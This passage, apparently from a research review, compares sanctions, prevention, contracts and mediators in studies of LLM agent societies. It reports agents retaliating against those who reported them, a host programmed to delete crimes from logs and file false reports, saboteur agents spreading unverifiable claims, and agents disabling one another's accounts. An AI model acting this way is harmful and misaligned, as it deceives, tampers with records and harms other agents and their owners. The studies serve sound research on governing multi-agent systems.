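Towns with sanctions had more crime than towns without them. The increase came entirely from Anchor, an agent instructed to seek conflict, whose total rose from 152 crimes to about 250. The other nine agents committed fewer crimes. With so few runs, this could be chance, but it would also make sense if threats influence agents that have other things to do and have no effect on one told to seek conflict.

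Agents reported few crimes in this study because they had to walk to the police station to do so. The third study let them report from anywhere and included five two-day runs with each kind of proof.

| | Uncertain proof | Signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Crimes by agents other than Anchor | 28 | 11 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Proven reports, each bringing a sanction | 21 | 36 |
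| Sanctions after which the same agent offended again | 18 | 31 |
| Crimes against agents that had reported | 15 | 17 |

Sanctioned agents soon offended again, after a median of one game hour, which is one turn. Of the eight sanctions with no later crime, seven came in the last two hours of a run, when the agent had little time left to offend. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions. In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report as further conflict and showed no sign of weighing the penalty. Offenders also attacked agents that had reported them. A system that depends on reports therefore exposes reporting agents to retaliation, while refusing crimes does not require reports.

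Making proof certain seems to have helped somewhat, since towns with the signed record had fewer crimes in four of the five pairs of runs. However, the instructions for agents in those towns also said that a reported crime is always proven, and this announcement may have reduced crime whether or not the proof itself did. A marketplace with reliable logs could provide both the proof and the announcement. The third study had no towns without sanctions, so it can't show whether either kind of sanction was better than none.

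### Why offending still paid

The experimenters roughly calculated what an offender gained and lost through intimidation. Each act gained the offender 80 influence, a proven report lost the offender 210, and about a third of crimes led to a report.

- With the signed record, the expected cost was 0.33 × 210, or about 69.
- With uncertain proof, it was 0.33 × 0.486 × 210, or about 34.

Intimidation was therefore profitable under both rules, because the sanction never met the deterrence condition. Even with certain proof, victims would have had to report more than 38% of crimes to make intimidation unprofitable, and with uncertain proof more than 78%. At the actual reporting rate, the penalty would have had to exceed 242 with the record and about 500 without it.

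An agent that weighed its gains and losses perfectly would also have kept offending, so these studies don't show that sanctions fail against such agents. But a larger penalty might not have stopped Anchor, because removing the reward for crime made no clear difference. The second study included towns where this reward was removed by giving influence no effect. In three pairs of runs, these towns had fewer crimes than matching towns where influence had an effect, and in the other three pairs they had more.

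*Guardrails Between Agents* also describes a simulation with a different result, called Law in Silico, in which agents committed fewer crimes when they perceived the punishment as more severe. That result concerned single decisions, so it doesn't show whether agents reoffend after a sanction.

### When the enforcer cheats

Someone has to run the software that refuses crimes. In the fourth study, the experimenters divided the ten agents among three organisations and combined refusal with sanctions. In some runs, Anchor's organisation hosted the whole system. When that organisation ran the system honestly, the system blocked 69 attempts and no crimes took place.

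The experimenters then programmed the host to cheat by letting its own agents commit crimes, deleting those crimes from the log and filing false reports against the other organisations' agents. Over five runs, Anchor committed 71 crimes, 39 of them against agents of its own organisation. The host upheld none of the agents' 42 complaints but all 55 of its own false reports, each of which brought a sanction against an innocent agent.

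Other runs had no host. Each organisation kept its own copy of the record, and an action took effect only if every organisation except the acting agent's accepted it. Similarly, a report was proven only if every organisation except the accused agent's found the crime in its copy. In these runs, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions.

The experimenters expected this from the design, and they tested only the three kinds of cheating described above. If any organisation can refuse another's actions, a dishonest one could presumably block its rivals' legitimate business. Two organisations could also conspire to convict the agents of the third.

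The other two organisations' agents kept complaining when the host was dishonest, filing 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. The experimenters had thought these agents might stop complaining or strike back. The agents attempted 5 crimes against the host's agents, compared with 6 when the host was honest, and the software blocked them all. Nobody proposed removing any of the host's agents, although the rules allowed it. So even a complete failure of enforcement did not start a feud, but the agents did nothing to defend themselves beyond complaining.

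These studies are a narrow test of sanctions. They used one model and at most five runs of each kind, and Anchor committed 90% of the crimes in the second study and 86% in the third. Runs lasted only two or three simulated days, which left little time for reputations to form. The agents had no way to attack the software that blocked crimes, so the absence of crimes under prevention shows only that the software worked as programmed. Two of the three authors designed the protocol behind the shared record, and all three designed the system of rules that runs on it. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run, which makes selective reporting less likely.

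### Punishment in public goods games

Games with a common pot show how models use sanctions when none has been told to seek conflict. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent chose a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pot. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend 1 token to give another agent 1 token or take 3 away from it.

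The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in an earlier experiment. o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Player | Average contribution | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
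| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |

The reasoning models generally contributed less, and o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time. It once explained that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. It seems to have avoided sanctions because it understood their effect. If a marketplace lets sellers choose whether to accept sanctions, the sellers it most needs to deter may therefore opt out.

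Every model rewarded more often than it punished, unlike the people. Llama and GPT-4o hardly punished at all, so their high contributions are weak evidence that punishment works. Punishment is also wasteful in this game, because it destroys four tokens, while a reward only moves one. At its high reasoning setting, o3-mini punished the most relative to its rewards and earned about 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed anything. The 37-token figure comes from a single run, and all these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

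Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, repeated an experiment that Herrmann and colleagues had run with students in 16 cities, using six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, as the players. Adding punishment raises people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens out of 20, but it lowered the models' contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

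Part of the reason may be that the models often punished the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, players who contributed more received more punishment, though the largest model tended to punish low contributors. At two of those three sizes, the pattern appeared in the first round, before anyone had been punished, so revenge can't explain it.

Teo also found almost no retaliation. The correlation between the punishment a player received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. But players never learned who had punished them, so they could not target a response, and the software counted any answer it couldn't read as a decision not to punish. Anchor's attacks on its accusers, and the sabotage in Anthropic's experiment with conflicting tasks, suggest that agents can retaliate when they can identify a target.

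### Contracts and mediators

Besides sanctions and outright refusal, some arrangements make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them. In its prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0.

If both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 1.5, defecting against a cooperator brings 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector brings 1.5 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 for defecting too. Cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does, and any payment above 1 has the same effect. The contract is a sanction that both sides agreed to in advance, with the money going to the victim.

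A mediator is closer to prevention. Each agent can let the mediator choose its move. If both do, the mediator cooperates for both, and if only one does, the mediator defects for that agent. An agent that delegates therefore can't be exploited, and it gives up only the chance to exploit the other agent.

Tewolde and colleagues tested these arrangements with six models in four games. The agents proposed contracts or mediators and voted on them. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which more successful models became more common.

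| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with new partners each round | 0.23 to 0.32 | Not tested |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In CoopEval, the newer models almost always defected when there was no arrangement, whether or not they were reasoning models, so the difference Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found between reasoning and non-reasoning models may not hold for later models. CoopEval did not test costly punishment separately, but repeated play, which works through the threat of retaliation, did almost as well as contracts and mediation after selection.

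Reputation may have done badly because the models used it to punish defection but not to reward cooperation. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

### Eight ways to run a marketplace

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared sanctions with other arrangements in a marketplace of 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produced one good and needed two others, so it had to trade. An agent that received an offer could accept it, refuse it, or take the goods without delivering its own. Scripted traders that always took the goods without delivering joined in rounds 51, 101 and 151, reaching 16 by round 151.

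The agents could talk to one another in all eight conditions, and Ng and Shen added one more arrangement in seven of them. The table shows the honest agents' average gain.

| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, no scripted cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 scripted cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator that completes or cancels trades | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and add trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
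| Regulator with rising penalties | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Talking only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court that charges a filing fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly punishment by other agents | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The two kinds of sanction had very different results. The regulator watched every agent, warned offenders, fined them 2, then 4, then 6, and finally suspended them for three rounds. It eased the penalty after two clean rounds. The regulator made no difference before the scripted cheats arrived, but by the last 50 rounds, honest agents under it were gaining about 13% more than honest agents that could only talk. No agent had to give up its own gains to punish another or take the risk of reporting one.

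Costly punishment, in which an agent could anonymously spend 1 to make another lose 3, did worst. Ng and Shen think this happened because agents left punishment to others. But if nobody had punished, the agents should have done about as well as those that could only talk, and they did much worse even before the cheats arrived. Ng and Shen also think agents avoided the court because of the fee and the fine for a false complaint, but for the same reason, avoidance alone doesn't explain the court's poor results. Perhaps agents punished one another too much, or put effort into disputes instead of trade.

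Contracts also did worse here than in CoopEval, probably because the agents had to negotiate a new one for each trade. With contracts, the agents completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk, and they broke 21% of the contracts that came due. A contract seems more useful when it covers a whole relationship.

Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. In a later test, they replaced the scripted cheats with language models instructed to sabotage the market. The first version of these saboteurs raised the honest agents' gains by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that the saboteurs accidentally helped by trading. If gains can change that much by accident, the regulator's 7% advantage over the whole run is uncertain. The gap between the mediator and costly punishment is much larger, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

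### When costly punishment helped

Costly punishment has worked for at least one language model. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents played a donor game in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate, and they scored even higher when they could pay to punish one another. Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o agents did not benefit from being able to punish.

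The game avoided two problems that sanctions had in the simulated CoordX town. No two agents met twice, so a punished agent could not later take revenge on its punisher. Punishment could also remove an agent from the population by making it poorer. The next generation would then not copy its strategy, so the population could improve even if no agent learned from a sanction. In the town, by contrast, Anchor stayed no matter how many sanctions it received.

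Owners could produce a similar effect by replacing agents that keep getting fined. But selection can also remove the agents that punish, since they use up some of their own resources each time. Vallinder and Hughes found that results varied between runs of the same model.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also found that punishment helped agents preserve a shared resource. Cooperation quickly declined when the researchers disabled punishment partway through. The agents in that test followed simple programmed rules, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

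### What prevention can't do

Ng and Shen conclude that preventing defection works better than punishing it, and the CoordX experimenters agree. But prevention was easy in both simulations. Each crime in the town had its own tool, so the software could block that tool without considering the circumstances. In the marketplace, the mediator only had to check that both sides delivered.

Many harmful acts use the same tools as legitimate ones. When A reserves all of B's lamps and cancels in the evening, it uses the same reservation system as honest buyers. The marketplace could limit each buyer to three unpaid reservations, but that would stop both A and a hotel that really wants ten lamps. If nine in ten large reservations are genuine, the limit blocks nine honest customers for every abuser. A simple contract under which buyers lose a deposit if they cancel late would discourage the abuse and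 still let the hotel place its order.

Software that refuses actions also can't reliably judge what a message means. The most effective saboteurs in Ng and Shen's marketplace exploited this by mentioning a real trade that an honest agent could verify, then adding an unverifiable claim that the partner was giving someone else better terms. They also wasted honest agents' time with tempting offers. The mediator still protected every trade that agents sent through it, but honest agents traded less with one another, and their total gains fell by 13%.

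Strict prevention can also make agents less useful. *Guardrails Between Agents* cites results for CaMeL, a security system that stops untrusted data from changing what an agent does. Agents completed 77% of test tasks with it and 84% without it. The CoordX experimenters did not measure this loss of usefulness in their town, where refusal removed four tools whose use was a crime by definition.

Prevention therefore seems best for acts that a system can recognise reliably and that almost never have a good use, such as logging in to another seller's account. The case is stronger if the damage is permanent, since no later sanction can restore deleted data. A mediator suits exchanges in which each side fears that the other won't deliver. Sanctions are still necessary for harms that become clear only afterwards. The experiments suggest imposing them automatically or through a central body, on someone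 who can respond to them, who will often be the owner.

Blocking a harmful act also leaves the reason for it in place. In Anthropic's translation experiment, stricter permissions could have stopped the agents from disabling one another's accounts. But the three agents would still have been instructed to install three incompatible versions of the same program, and someone would have had to decide between them.
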